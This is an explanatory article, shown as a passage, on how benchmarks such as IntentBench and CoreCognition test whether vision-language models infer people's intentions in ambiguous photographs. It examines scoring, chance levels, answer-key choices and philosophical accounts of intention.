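# Testing whether multimodal language models understand intentions in ambiguous everyday scenes

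## What does it mean to test a model on people's intentions?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Researchers have built several tests in which a VLM sees a picture of people doing something and must say what they intend. Some use everyday scenes that look odd or unclear. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, IntentBench, whose current version has 100 images of ambiguous real-world social situations.

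Testing models on people's intentions has practical value because assistants and robots act on what they take people to want. *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines intent recognition as inferring a user's underlying goal from text, speech or other interaction data, and lists uses in voice assistants, smart homes and driver assistance. Much of that work concerns people who are talking to the machine, but machines that move among people also have to deal with people who aren't talking to them. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) gives the examples of a driverless car, which must anticipate what a nearby driver can and cannot see, and an industrial robot, which should work out whether a coworker can see an object before handing it over. These examples are about sight, but such machines also need to infer what people are trying to do. A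 household robot that finds someone in a large fish tank should respond differently if the person is cleaning it than if the person has fallen in.

### What the model gets, and how its answer becomes a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and writes an answer by predicting one token after another. In a common design for VLMs, a separate network called an image encoder first turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors. The language model processes these vectors together with the words of the question and outputs text, which can be anything from a single letter to a long explanation. The model has no access to the people in the scene beyond the picture and the question, and a single photograph doesn't show the minutes before or after.

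One IntentBench item pairs a picture of a person inside a fish tank with the question "What do the people in the picture intend to do?" The options are (A) swimming at home, (B) catching a fish, (C) practising diving and (D) cleaning the tank. Gao and colleagues count D as correct, which makes it the answer key. Each question came with an instruction to reply directly with a number, yes or no, or an option's letter, so replies are easy to check against the key.

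GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, chose D. When Gao and colleagues asked for its reasons, it wrote that the person appeared to have cleaning tools and seemed to be scrubbing parts of the tank. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is weak evidence of how the model chose D. But the explanation does mention the visual detail that would determine the correct answer.

A model could instead describe the intention in its own words, but then someone has to judge whether "getting rid of algae" counts as "cleaning the tank". *LaViSA* (2026), a benchmark in which a model matches an image to one reading of an ambiguous sentence, uses multiple choice because automatic measures that compare a free answer with a reference answer depend strongly on which language model does the comparing. The drawback of multiple choice is that the model never has to think of the intention unaided.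 It only has to pick the best of a few candidates that somebody else wrote, and two of the four in the fish-tank item, swimming and diving in an aquarium, are implausible.

To interpret a score, readers need to know the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing among the options. The probability of guessing an item with *k* options correctly is 1/*k*, and a test's chance level is the average of these probabilities over its items. If every item has four options, the chance level is 25%, which is roughly the figure Gao and colleagues give for IntentBench. On 100 such items, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3 items, so a guesser will usually get between 17 and 33 right. A model that scores 30% on such a test has not clearly done better than guessing.

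The human baseline is the score of people who answered the same questions as the model. For IntentBench, these were 22 college students. The baseline can be well below 100%. *IntentVLM* (2026) lists a human score of about 78% on IntentQA, a set of questions about intentions in videos of daily life. A model with that score would match the human baseline but still disagree with the answer key on more than one question in five. Some of the human "errors" may be mistakes and others may be sensible readings that differ from the key, but the score alone doesn't show which are which.

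### Movement, action, intention, motive and belief

The word "intend" in the fish-tank question refers to one level at which the picture can be described. The most basic level is movement, in this case an arm going back and forth. We can learn little from movement alone about what a person is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* (2002) begins with a person whose head moves. She may have moved it, or something else may have. If she moved it, she may be showing agreement or shaking an insect off her ear. An action here means something a person does, rather than something that happens to her. In the tank, the action is scrubbing the glass.

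An intention is what the person is trying to bring about by the action, in this case a clean tank. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply that she did not know she was doing that. Someone whose brush squeaks against the glass without her noticing is making a noise, but not intentionally.

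"Intend" also has more than one use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) lists intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. The fish-tank question, "What do they intend to do?", could be about what happens next or about the purpose of what is happening now. Here the answer is the same either way, since a person halfway through cleaning a tank presumably also intends to finish. The answers would differ for someone photographed putting on a coat, who is getting dressed now and going out later. IntentQA separates some of these uses. According to *IntentVLM*, it has separate question types for the intention that explains an action, how an intention leads to an outcome, the action that will follow, and the earlier intention behind an outcome.

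Two people might clean the same fish tank with the same intention but different motives behind it, one out of fondness for the fish and the other for a wage. Anscombe held that "motive" is a wider notion than "intention" because it includes such things as revenge, which is a response to a past event. The difference can matter a great deal in court. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) discusses the English case of Inglis, in which a mother gave a lethal injection of heroin to her son, who had fallen into a coma after a head injury. The court convicted her of murder because she had intended to kill him. Her motive, to end what she saw as his suffering, had no bearing on the conviction.

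There is no agreement on how sharply motives differ from intentions. On one view that Güver describes, motives give the "why" of an action and intentions give the "what". On the rival view, a motive is a further intention that the nearer one serves. This dispute can affect which answers a test should accept. If motives are only further intentions, "to keep the fish healthy" is as good an answer to the fish-tank question as "to clean the tank", and an answer key that excludes it needs some other justification.

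Beliefs are what the person takes to be true, and they connect an aim with an action. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone acts for a reason when she favours actions of some kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The person in the tank favours getting rid of the algae and believes that scrubbing does it. The belief may be false. Perhaps the walls are soft plastic and the brush is ruining them. The intention was still to clean the tank, and an observer who judged only by the result would misidentify it.

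### Where intentions fit within theory of mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these states to predict behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them makes prediction possible. They had no doubt that people attribute purpose or intention more widely than any other state.

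Their own experiment already had much the same form as a modern benchmark item. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videos of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas, which hung overhead, for instance, or lay outside the bars behind a box. After each showing, Sarah chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks off a box.

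Premack and Woodruff believed that Sarah had grasped what the actor wanted. They ruled out the possibility that she had merely matched objects in the video to objects in the photograph, since every scene contained all the objects. But they conceded that the experiment could not show whether she had understood the actor's goal, recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it, or put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done. A model's choice of option D leaves the same kind of question open, and a model has seen far more familiar sequences than Sarah had.

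Psychologists have since split theory of mind into many parts. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) found 220 measures for children under six and sorted what they cover into emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears), knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal speech. They stress that theory of mind is not a single ability, so a high score on intentions is, by itself, limited evidence of other abilities, such as understanding false beliefs. Gao and colleagues tested intentions alongside a related skill, perspective-taking, which means working out what another person can see (level 1) or how it looks from their position (level 2).

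Beaudoin and colleagues also exclude inferring people's feelings from the situation alone, although this resembles theory of mind. They follow a model of social understanding that assigns such inferences to a separate system. For example, we can infer that people in black at a cemetery are at a funeral and therefore sad, without considering what any particular mourner has in mind. The fish-tank item may allow the same kind of inference, since a brush and a dirty tank suggest cleaning, whoever is holding the brush. It's harder to rely on this sort of knowledge when scenes are unusual, as IntentBench's are, but they can still contain ordinary clues.

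### Why a scene can be ambiguous

People mostly recognize intentions without effort. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, cites Anscombe's remark that anyone who describes what a man is doing will usually list things he is doing intentionally, and that these are often obvious enough to need no checking. An ambiguous scene is an exception because its visible facts fit more than one reasonable account of what someone intends. This can happen for three reasons.

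Sometimes a picture leaves out a fact needed to determine what a person intends. Zhao and colleagues write that visual information may be insufficient because of partial occlusion, changes in lighting and limits of perspective. If the frame of the tank covered the person's hands, nobody could tell whether they held a brush or a net, but a second photograph from the other side would show which.

In other scenes, everything relevant is visible but still fits several goals. Suppose the person is visibly holding a net, with fish all around. They could be catching a fish for dinner or moving the fish to a bucket before cleaning. It would help to know what happened earlier, what the person does next, or what they say if asked, but a better camera would not help. This ambiguity is central to IntentQA, where, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the same action may imply a different intent in a different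 context.

By this standard the fish-tank item is only mildly ambiguous. If the person has cleaning tools, as GPT-4o reported, only one of the four options fits. The scene is odd but not unclear, and a test of mostly odd scenes would mainly measure whether a model can find the sensible explanation for a strange sight.

The remaining source of ambiguity is language, because one action can have several true descriptions. In an example of Davidson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, intentional under all but the last. The person in the tank may likewise be scrubbing the glass, cleaning the tank and looking after the fish, all on purpose and at the same time. More photographs would not show that one of these is the real intention,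 and neither would an interview, since the person could honestly say yes to each. If a test question offers two of them as competing options, the model has to choose between true answers.

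## How is a benchmark of ambiguous scenes built, and how do models score?

Psychologists who study how people understand actions often use simple cartoons made with physics simulation software. These let experimenters control every detail, but critics object that they lack realism and so reveal little about how people handle real situations. Gao and colleagues based IntentBench on real-world scenes because of this criticism.

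The choice of scenes in IntentBench draws on Ruozhiba, a collection of trick questions from a Chinese internet forum. Ruozhiba is part of COIG-CQIA, a set of Chinese-language training examples for language models. Its questions are in text, and many rely on wordplay or a false assumption, so the obvious reading is wrong. IntentBench applies this idea to pictures of scenes that look absurd until the viewer understands the person's purpose.

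In one picture, a woman has attached a small fan to a pair of chopsticks. The options for her intention are to eat the fan, to cool herself, to cool the hot noodles faster, or to drink soup, and the answer marked correct is cooling the noodles. In another, a woman rides through a ticket barrier on a man's shoulders, and the answer marked correct is "To avoid paying the fare".

The wrong options vary a lot in quality. Some are silly, such as eating the fan. Some are mistaken but conceivable, such as climbing down from the ceiling, offered for a person who stands on an upended sofa to change a lightbulb. Many others describe what is visible but leave out the purpose, such as "To ride on a man's neck" at the ticket barrier. These are the most useful for a test of intention, because a model that only identifies the visible action will pick them. Silly options mostly make guessing easier, since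 a model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

Gao and colleagues print 16 example items, of which 14 have four options and two have three. If the whole set has the same mix, the chance level is about 26%, close to the 25% mentioned earlier.

The current version of the paper describes a set of 100 items. Earlier versions describe 200, including 100 that show ambiguous real-world situations, and the set also includes cartoon stimuli from developmental psychology. A score on the 200 items would therefore mix two rather different tests.

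### What happened when 37 models took the test

Gao and colleagues tested 37 models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The other 34 were open models, which anyone can download. Most of these had between half a billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The paper also mentions Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but doesn't list either among the models tested. All 37 models answered zero-shot, meaning they saw no worked examples before the question.

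The 22 students who provided the human baseline were told to skip any question that they found ambiguous or couldn't answer within 90 seconds. It isn't clear how these skips affected the baseline. According to the paper, a skipped question counted as a failure, but the researchers also divided each question's result by the number of people who answered it, which would exclude the skips. Excluding them would raise the human score on the very scenes that people found unclear. The baseline was bound to be high in any case, because Gao and colleagues rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of people got right.

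Every model beat chance, and the best ones, including GPT-4o, scored close to the human baseline. Gao and colleagues show the individual scores in a chart but do not give the exact numbers. The same models did much worse on PerspectBench, the companion test of perspective-taking.

Larger models tended to do better. Gao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 37 scores:

accuracy = 0.3925 + 0.0599 × size

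They do not state the unit of size, but it can't be billions of parameters, because the line would then give a model with 13 billion parameters an accuracy of 0.3925 + 0.0599 × 13, or 117%. The axis is presumably logarithmic. If so, doubling a model's size goes with a gain of about two percentage points if the logarithm is base 10, four if it is natural and six if it is base 2.

The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.28, so differences in size account for 28% of the variation in scores between models. The rest reflects noise and other differences between the models, such as training data and image encoders. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so their positions on the size axis have to be estimates. The result supports the claim that bigger models of that period were usually better at these items, but it gives little basis for predicting any particular model's score.

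### What GPT-4o got wrong

Gao and colleagues also print four items that GPT-4o failed, along with the explanations it gave after answering. In one, a man is carrying a large sign listing safety rules. The answer marked correct is that he intends to deliver the sign, but GPT-4o chose "To tell the others to behave safely" and cited the rules. It seems to have used the sign's text as evidence of what the man wanted. In another, people are doing something to a child in a chair. GPT-4o interpreted this as restraining the child, perhaps for medical reasons, but the answer marked correct is that they are getting the child out.

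The other two failures are less clear-cut. One picture shows people with a ladder laid across a stairwell, and the keyed answer is that they intend to work on something high on the wall. GPT-4o chose the option about positioning the ladder across the stairwell, but explained that the ladder was there so that someone could reach and work on the high wall, which amounts to the keyed answer. In the last item, the keyed answer is "To clean a gutter without using ladders". GPT-4o chose "None of above" and wrote that the people were probably doing maintenance, such as checking for repairs or clearing out debris.

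In two of the four published failures, the model picks the wrong letter, but its explanation comes close to the intended reading. Four hand-picked items can't show how common this is, and such explanations are weak evidence. Still, scoring by letter alone gives these answers no credit, and gives full credit to a model that picks the right letter for a bad reason.

### How precise is a score on 100 items?

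Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 items right. If we treat the items as a random sample of similar scenes that researchers could have photographed, the standard error of the score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points either way, so the model's accuracy on scenes of this kind could plausibly be between 78% and 92%. With 200 items, the margin would be about 5 points.

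This margin makes "near-human" a weak finding. If a model scores 85% and people score 90%, the true gap could be zero or about ten points.

Comparing two models is somewhat easier because they answer the same items, so only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. For example, one model might score 85 and another 80, with ten items that only the first gets right and five that only the second does. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. The ranking of models that score within a few points of one another on IntentBench is therefore mostly noise.

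The calculation also assumes that the items are a representative sample of some wider set of scenes. Gao and colleagues picked odd scenes, many of which show improvised or unsafe work with ladders, sofas and rooftops. Adding similar pictures would reduce the margin of error but would not help us judge how models interpret a family dinner or a quarrel in the street.

### CoreCognition, the larger project

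IntentBench belongs to a wider project by many of the same researchers. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced the resulting benchmark, CoreCognition. It has 1,503 questions on 12 concepts that children acquire, including object permanence (things continue to exist when out of sight), conservation (pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change how much there is), perspective-taking, tool use and intentionality. The questions come with single images, sets of images or videos.

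The short definition of intentionality is "To see what others want", while that of perspective-taking is "To see what others see". In a longer definition of intentionality, Li and colleagues give the example of someone reaching for a cup, which an observer should understand to mean that the person wants to drink. This is broader than intention in the strict sense because it also covers wanting, and drinking could equally count as a further aim behind the immediate one of getting hold of the cup. A score on these questions therefore measures how well a model reads people's purposes in general.

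The researchers arranged the concepts by psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. They placed intentionality, tool use and mechanical reasoning in the last stage, which begins at about age 11 or 12.

Twelve annotators with a college education in cognitive science, computer science or statistics wrote the questions. For each concept, they first devised five to ten prototypes, or abstract situations such as "a ball is hidden under one of several cups". They turned each prototype into many concrete questions, using pictures from the internet, public datasets, image generators, simulations and their own cameras. Each question had to meet three criteria. A model without the ability being tested should get it wrong, the question should depend as little as possible on other abilities, and the text alone should not reveal the answer. Annotators from other groups checked every question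 twice, and 20 people recruited online answered them as a further check.

Designing a test that a model without the tested ability will fail is hard, because nobody knows in advance all the other ways to reach the right option. Li and colleagues concede that models still exploit shortcuts in CoreCognition, which may inflate the models' scores. They studied the problem using "concept hacking", which pairs a question with a picture altered to reverse the correct answer.

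### How CoreCognition turns answers into scores

Models often favour certain positions in a list of options. A model that favours A will do better on questions where A is correct. CoreCognition corrects for this by rotating the options. The model answers each four-option question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Its score is the share of replies that are correct, so a model that always answers A gets 25%.

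A stricter rule would give credit only when the model is right in every rotation. Li and colleagues rejected it because it pushes the chance level close to zero. A random guesser would pass a four-option question only once in 256 (4⁴) attempts. The chosen rule keeps chance at the usual level, but a model that is right in three of four rotations still gets 75% for an answer that changes with the order of the options. Four replies to one question are also not independent evidence, so the sampling margin still depends mainly on the number of different questions, which is at least a little over 95 for each concept. The margin for intentionality is therefore about as wide as for IntentBench.

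Models also don't always reply with a letter. When Li and colleagues accepted only replies identical to an option, they could not match 53% of replies to any option, so scores would have depended as much on following format instructions as on anything else. Their final method first looks for set patterns, such as "Answer:" followed by an option. If none fits, four language models judge which option the reply supports, and at least three must agree. This left 6.5% of replies unmatched, which they counted as wrong.

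The prompt also affects scores. Li and colleagues tested 230 models with 11 prompts. Most prompts made little difference, including one that offered a 200-dollar tip. But accuracy across all concepts rose by more than 6% when the prompt explained the concept the question was about. A model that improves after reading an explanation presumably already had some of the relevant ability but failed to apply it without that help.

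### Scores on intentionality

On CoreCognition's intentionality questions, people scored 81.98%, GPT-4o scored 85.20%, and OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.54%. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are historical.

The table in Li and colleagues almost certainly misprints the intentionality scores of seven models, including InternVL3-78B, a large open model. It lists them at between 24% and 35%, which is about chance. The columns follow Piaget's stages, but the numbers in these rows make sense only if they are in alphabetical order of concept. In that order, the figures of about 30% belong to perspective-taking, where nearly all models do badly, and the seven models score between 70% and 80% on intentionality. The paper's text also describes reasoning models as near their ceiling on intentionality, which would make little sense if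 several of them scored at chance.

An independent run settles the matter. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, tested newer models on CoreCognition as one of eight benchmarks and included InternVL3-78B. They report chance-adjusted accuracy, which is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, or 100 when written as a percentage. InternVL3-78B got 74.58 on intentionality. The chance level for these questions is 26.72%, so its plain accuracy was 0.7458 × 0.7328 + 0.2672, or about 81%. The same conversion gives the following scores for the other models that Cai and colleagues tested.

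| Who answered | Accuracy on intentionality | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.0% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | Li and colleagues |
| o1 | 87.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | 86.3% | Cai and colleagues, converted |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | Cai and colleagues, converted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | Cai and colleagues, converted |

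The two sources used different prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little. Cai and colleagues told the models to think step by step. When they used the benchmark's own prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.0%, about five points lower on the same questions.

GPT-5 and o1 score almost the same, although OpenAI released them about eight months apart and GPT-5 is much stronger on most tests. Both may be near the highest score the questions allow. If annotators marked a debatable answer as correct for one question in ten, even a perfect model could not reliably score above about 90%. Much stronger models have come out since Cai and colleagues published these results in October 2025, but a gain of a few points on this set would be hard to interpret.

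It is also unclear what it means for a model to outscore people. Its answers match the annotators' answer keys more often than people's answers do, which could reflect better judgement, more care than online workers take, or a better sense of which answer a question writer has in mind.

Comparing models' performance on this concept with their performance on simpler ones is more informative than comparing models with people on this concept alone. On object permanence, GPT-4o scored about 53% and people 88%. Li and colleagues found that, across their models, performance was best on the abilities that develop late in children and worst on many that develop early. They suggest that models may do well on the late ones by matching patterns, without the understanding that underlies these abilities in people. These results alone don't establish this, since questions about purposes may just be closer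 to what people write about, and so to the text models learn from.

### A larger set, and another test called IntentBench

*Human-MME* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has 19,945 questions about pictures of people, and intention is one of the eight areas it covers. Each type of question has at least 340 examples, which reduces the margin of error on a score of 85% to about 4 points. But most of the pictures come from stock-photo sites and a dataset of people handling objects, so the scenes are ordinary and nobody selected them for ambiguity.

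At this scale, the researchers used models to draft the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described each person's behaviour and plausible intentions. Qwen3, a text-only model from the same company, turned the description into a statement of intention, which human experts reviewed and corrected.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B then got the top score for intention, 88.1%, against 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79.2% for GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter version also beat both, with 84.1%. On CoreCognition, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored well below Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Cai and colleagues, at about 78% by the same conversion as before. Liu and colleagues knew that a model might favour answers in its own style and relied on Qwen3 and the experts to prevent this. The scores suggest that they may not have fully succeeded, but don't prove it, because some models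 from other developers also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions.

A second benchmark, also called IntentBench, is unrelated to the photographs of Gao and colleagues. The HumanOmniV2 team, whose model takes video and sound, released it in 2025 with 2,689 questions about 633 videos. The questions cover social situations, emotions and whether a speaker is lying. HumanOmniV2 scores about 69% on it. An "IntentBench score" could therefore refer to either test.

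An audit of the video test gives evidence of how much wrong options affect scores. de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, found that the test's developers had tried to make 1,264 questions harder by replacing wrong options with correct answers to other questions about the same video. Such an option is true of the video but doesn't answer the question. HumanOmniV2 got 88.1% of these questions right with the original options and 75.9% with the replacements. Only the wrong options differed, so they account for the 12-point drop. The swaps also broke some questions, for instance by adding an option identical to the correct answer. In all, de Vries and colleagues removed 192 broken questions, about 7% of the test.

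Scores on the photographs in the original IntentBench are probably just as sensitive to this choice. Replacing "To eat a small fan" with a second sensible purpose would likely lower scores, even though the picture and the woman's intention would be the same.

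## What makes one answer correct when a scene allows several?

Some published IntentBench items already offer two sensible answers. In the turnstile item, where a woman rides through a ticket barrier on a man's shoulders, Gao and colleagues count "To avoid paying the fare" as correct. But riding on his neck is another of the options, and she is doing that on purpose too.

In another item, someone stands on another person's shoulders, holding a drill and looking at the ceiling. The options are to repair the ceiling, to hold a drill, or to get down from the ceiling, and the printed key is "To hold a drill". GPT-4o chose the same letter, but explained that the people were trying to reach the ceiling and possibly repair something there, which fits the repair option better. The figure probably contains a mistake. The printed question is about a man "holding a sign", but neither the options nor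 GPT-4o's explanation mentions a sign, so someone may have copied the question from another item. If the options are also in the wrong order, the intended key and GPT-4o's intended answer may both have been "To repair the ceiling". If the figure is right, the correct answer to this item is the visible act, whereas the correct answer to the turnstile item is the purpose.

In a third item, a man is using a grinder with a plastic bag over his head. The answer marked correct is that he wants to protect himself from flying sparks. GPT-4o agreed, and added that the bag could suffocate him. The other options are that he wants to keep blood off his face, that he wants to avoid breathing poisonous fumes when the bag melts, and both of these. They are partly jokes, since the fumes would come from the bag. A man who covers his head while grinding may well want to keep off sparks, dust and fumes, but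 nobody can choose that answer because the only combined option leaves out the sparks.

### One action under many descriptions

Anscombe uses the example of a man at a pump to explain how several answers can all be true. The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping water, and if we then ask why he is pumping, that he is refilling the supply. Anscombe points out that each answer is often a further description of the same action, so asking "Why?" repeatedly puts the descriptions in order. Each one gives an intention behind the action as the previous one describes it. The question "What does he intend to do?" therefore has several true answers, and the most useful one depends on what the questioner wants to know.

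It's hard to avoid this problem by always accepting the last description in the series, because it's not obvious where a series ends. On Anscombe's account, we can keep asking "What for?" until the person says what is desirable about the thing he wants. The answer key for the turnstile scene stops before that point, because we could still ask the woman why she wants to avoid the fare. She might be short of money or enjoy the risk. The key for an item with a ladder and an air conditioner stops even earlier. Its answer is that the people want to access the unit, while GPT-4o's explanation also includes their purpose in accessing it, which is to repair or install it.

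The plastic bag poses a different problem because it might serve two separate aims, keeping off sparks and keeping off dust, and the first is not a means to the second. Anscombe offers a way to tell which aim the man has, but it requires talking to him, which we can't do with a man in a photograph. She holds that someone does one thing in order to achieve another only if he would treat "but that won't achieve it" as a reason not to do it with that aim. Suppose we tell the man that the bag won't stop sparks. If he takes it off, sparks were probably his reason. If he says "I know, it's for the dust", sparks weren't his reason.

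### High-level and low-level answers

The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory, which concerns the descriptions people use for their own actions. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) treat one description as higher-level than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first by doing the second. For example, people prepare for guests by cleaning the house, and clean the house by washing the floors. Low-level descriptions give the details of how someone acts, and high-level ones give the reason or the effect.

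By this test, at least six of the 12 example items in the December 2024 version of Gao and colleagues' paper include both a high-level and a low-level description of what the person is doing.

| Scene | Lower-level option | Higher-level option | Which one is the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at a ticket barrier | Ride on a man's neck | Avoid paying the fare | Higher |
| Bottles on a checkered floor | Put bottles on the ground | Play floor chess | Higher |
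| Person on an upended sofa | Climb on a sofa | Change a lightbulb | Higher |
| Person braced between two walls | Stand high with feet against the wall | Check the bulb | Higher |
| Person on a car roof with a fridge | Stay on the roof | Stop the fridge slipping off | Higher |
| Person with a drill near a ceiling | Hold a drill | Repair the ceiling | Lower, as printed |

The correct answer is the higher-level option in five of the six items, so a model could do well on such items just by choosing the option that sounds most like a purpose. The question "What does the woman intend to do?" doesn't specify a level. "Why is the woman riding on the man's shoulders?" would be better because it mentions the riding and asks for the reason.

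Psychologists also use this kind of choice in a questionnaire with no correct answers, to measure how people differ in the way they think about actions. UBC Sauder's *Behavior Identification Form (BIF)* describes 25 items, each with a low-level and a high-level description of an action. For "making a list", the choices are "writing things down" and "getting organized". People who often pick the low-level description think more concretely, but they haven't misunderstood anyone. The same preference would lower their scores on IntentBench.

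Some evidence suggests that the level people choose also depends on whom they are watching. *What do I think you're doing?* (2006) found that people described the actions of someone they liked at a higher level, and those of someone suffering misfortune at a lower one. It also found that people who chose high-level descriptions attributed more intention and thought to the person they were judging. This link may not hold up, however. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Hin and Feldman (2021) repeated the first study and found a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.30 originally, with a 90% confidence interval that included zero. If the link did hold up, it would give test authors some reason to prefer high-level answers, as a sign that the test-taker has considered the other person's mind.

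### Four possible grounds for an answer key

The simplest basis for an answer key is the author's judgement. But an author who neither took the photograph nor knows the people in it has no more information about them than any other viewer. The author knows which answer the question is supposed to have, but that isn't evidence of what the people intend. Cross-checks by other annotators, which Li and colleagues used for CoreCognition, can catch careless mistakes but can't correct an assumption that all the annotators share, such as the assumption that "intend" asks for a purpose.

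Agreement among observers shows what people usually conclude from a scene, which is useful for an assistant that has to act as people expect, but it doesn't make the conclusion true. People sometimes stage absurd scenes as jokes for the camera. If the woman with a fan on her chopsticks was posing for a funny photo, she may not have cared how hot her noodles were, no matter how many viewers think she did.

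We could also ask the people in the picture. An example from Anscombe shows why their answers carry special weight. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, his list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, it can still be a correct record of what he meant to buy, and the mistake is in his shopping. An observer's answer key is like the detective's list because it tries to record facts about someone else, while a person's own statement of what they meant to do is more like the shopper's list.

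Even so, her statement wouldn't always settle the question. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows the water is poisonous but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. The same doubt would arise if a woman without a ticket said she only wanted a ride on someone's shoulders.

People can also be sincere but wrong about their own behaviour. Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) discuss confabulation, in which patients give made-up explanations of their actions and believe them. Healthy people's accounts of what they are doing can also change. Wegner and colleagues describe a study in which people at different stages of getting married said what the act meant to them. A month before the wedding, "expressing my love" was a common description. The day before, people favoured details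 such as "hiring a photographer". A month after, they more often agreed with "getting problems".

Wegner and colleagues also found that they could influence such descriptions. They asked 61 students to list either things they did as part of going to college or things they did as a result of it. The students then read a fake newspaper article claiming either that college improves people's sex lives or that it harms them. Those who had listed the details of going to college, rather than the results, were more inclined to believe whichever version they read. In a second experiment, some students drank coffee from awkward cups, which made them concentrate on the details of drinking. They were easier to persuade that drinking coffee was a way of seeking stimulation, or of avoiding it, and then turned the music up or down to match. The coffee result is more worrying for answer keys because it suggests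 that a question about someone's purpose can change what the person does next, as well as what they report.

The last possible basis for calling an answer correct is a script or simulator that sets the actor's goal in advance. This removes the need to guess what the actor intends, but the goal may still have several true descriptions, and the picture may not show enough to reveal it.

### What the 80% rule does to ambiguous scenes

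Gao and colleagues used their own judgement to decide the correct answers in IntentBench, then checked them against other people's answers. As the previous section mentioned, they rewrote a question if fewer than 80% of people chose the answer in their key, and gave the new version to new people. A question would therefore have failed the check if 95% of people had agreed on a different option, just as it would have if they had split evenly.

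If all 22 students answered a question, at least 18 would have to choose the keyed option, because 17 out of 22 is only 77%. The chance of this depends on the share of the wider population that would choose that option. The binomial distribution gives the following figures.

| Share of people who would choose the key | Chance that the question passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 16% |
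| 80% | 54% |
| 90% | 94% |

The rule therefore removes nearly every question on which people are evenly divided, and those are the questions where a scene's ambiguity would matter most. Some of the remaining scenes look strange, but almost everyone interprets them the same way. Others may still be ambiguous, but their answer options hide the ambiguity. If two readings of a picture are equally popular, the researchers can keep the picture and replace one of the readings with something silly. Agreement then rises, although the scene is no clearer.

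The check is also imprecise near the cutoff. If 80% of 22 people choose the key, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 22) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percentage points. The share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 97%. The true margin may be larger, because 22 is the total number of participants and the revised questions went to new people. If only 11 people answered a question, the margin would be about 24 points.

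Rewriting gives doubtful questions more chances to pass. A question on which 70% of people would choose the answer marked correct has about a one-in-six chance of passing each check. If the researchers revised it twice without changing anything important, it would have about a 42% chance of passing at least one of the three checks. Gao and colleagues don't report how many rounds they needed.

The instruction to skip unclear questions could also hide disagreement. Suppose eight of the 22 students skip a question because they can't tell what it means, and 12 of the other 14 choose the key. Agreement is 86% among those who answered but only 55% among all the students. The paper describes two ways of handling skips, and this question would pass easily under one of them.

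If the turnstile item went through this check, most students chose "To avoid paying the fare", even though "To ride on a man's neck" is also true. They probably realised that anyone looking at the picture can see the riding, so the questioner must want to know something else. In that case, they had to work out the questioner's intention as well as the woman's. The check also makes the printed key for the drill item harder to believe, because at least 80% of people would have had to prefer "To hold a drill" to "To repair the ceiling".

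### Does a test need agreed answers?

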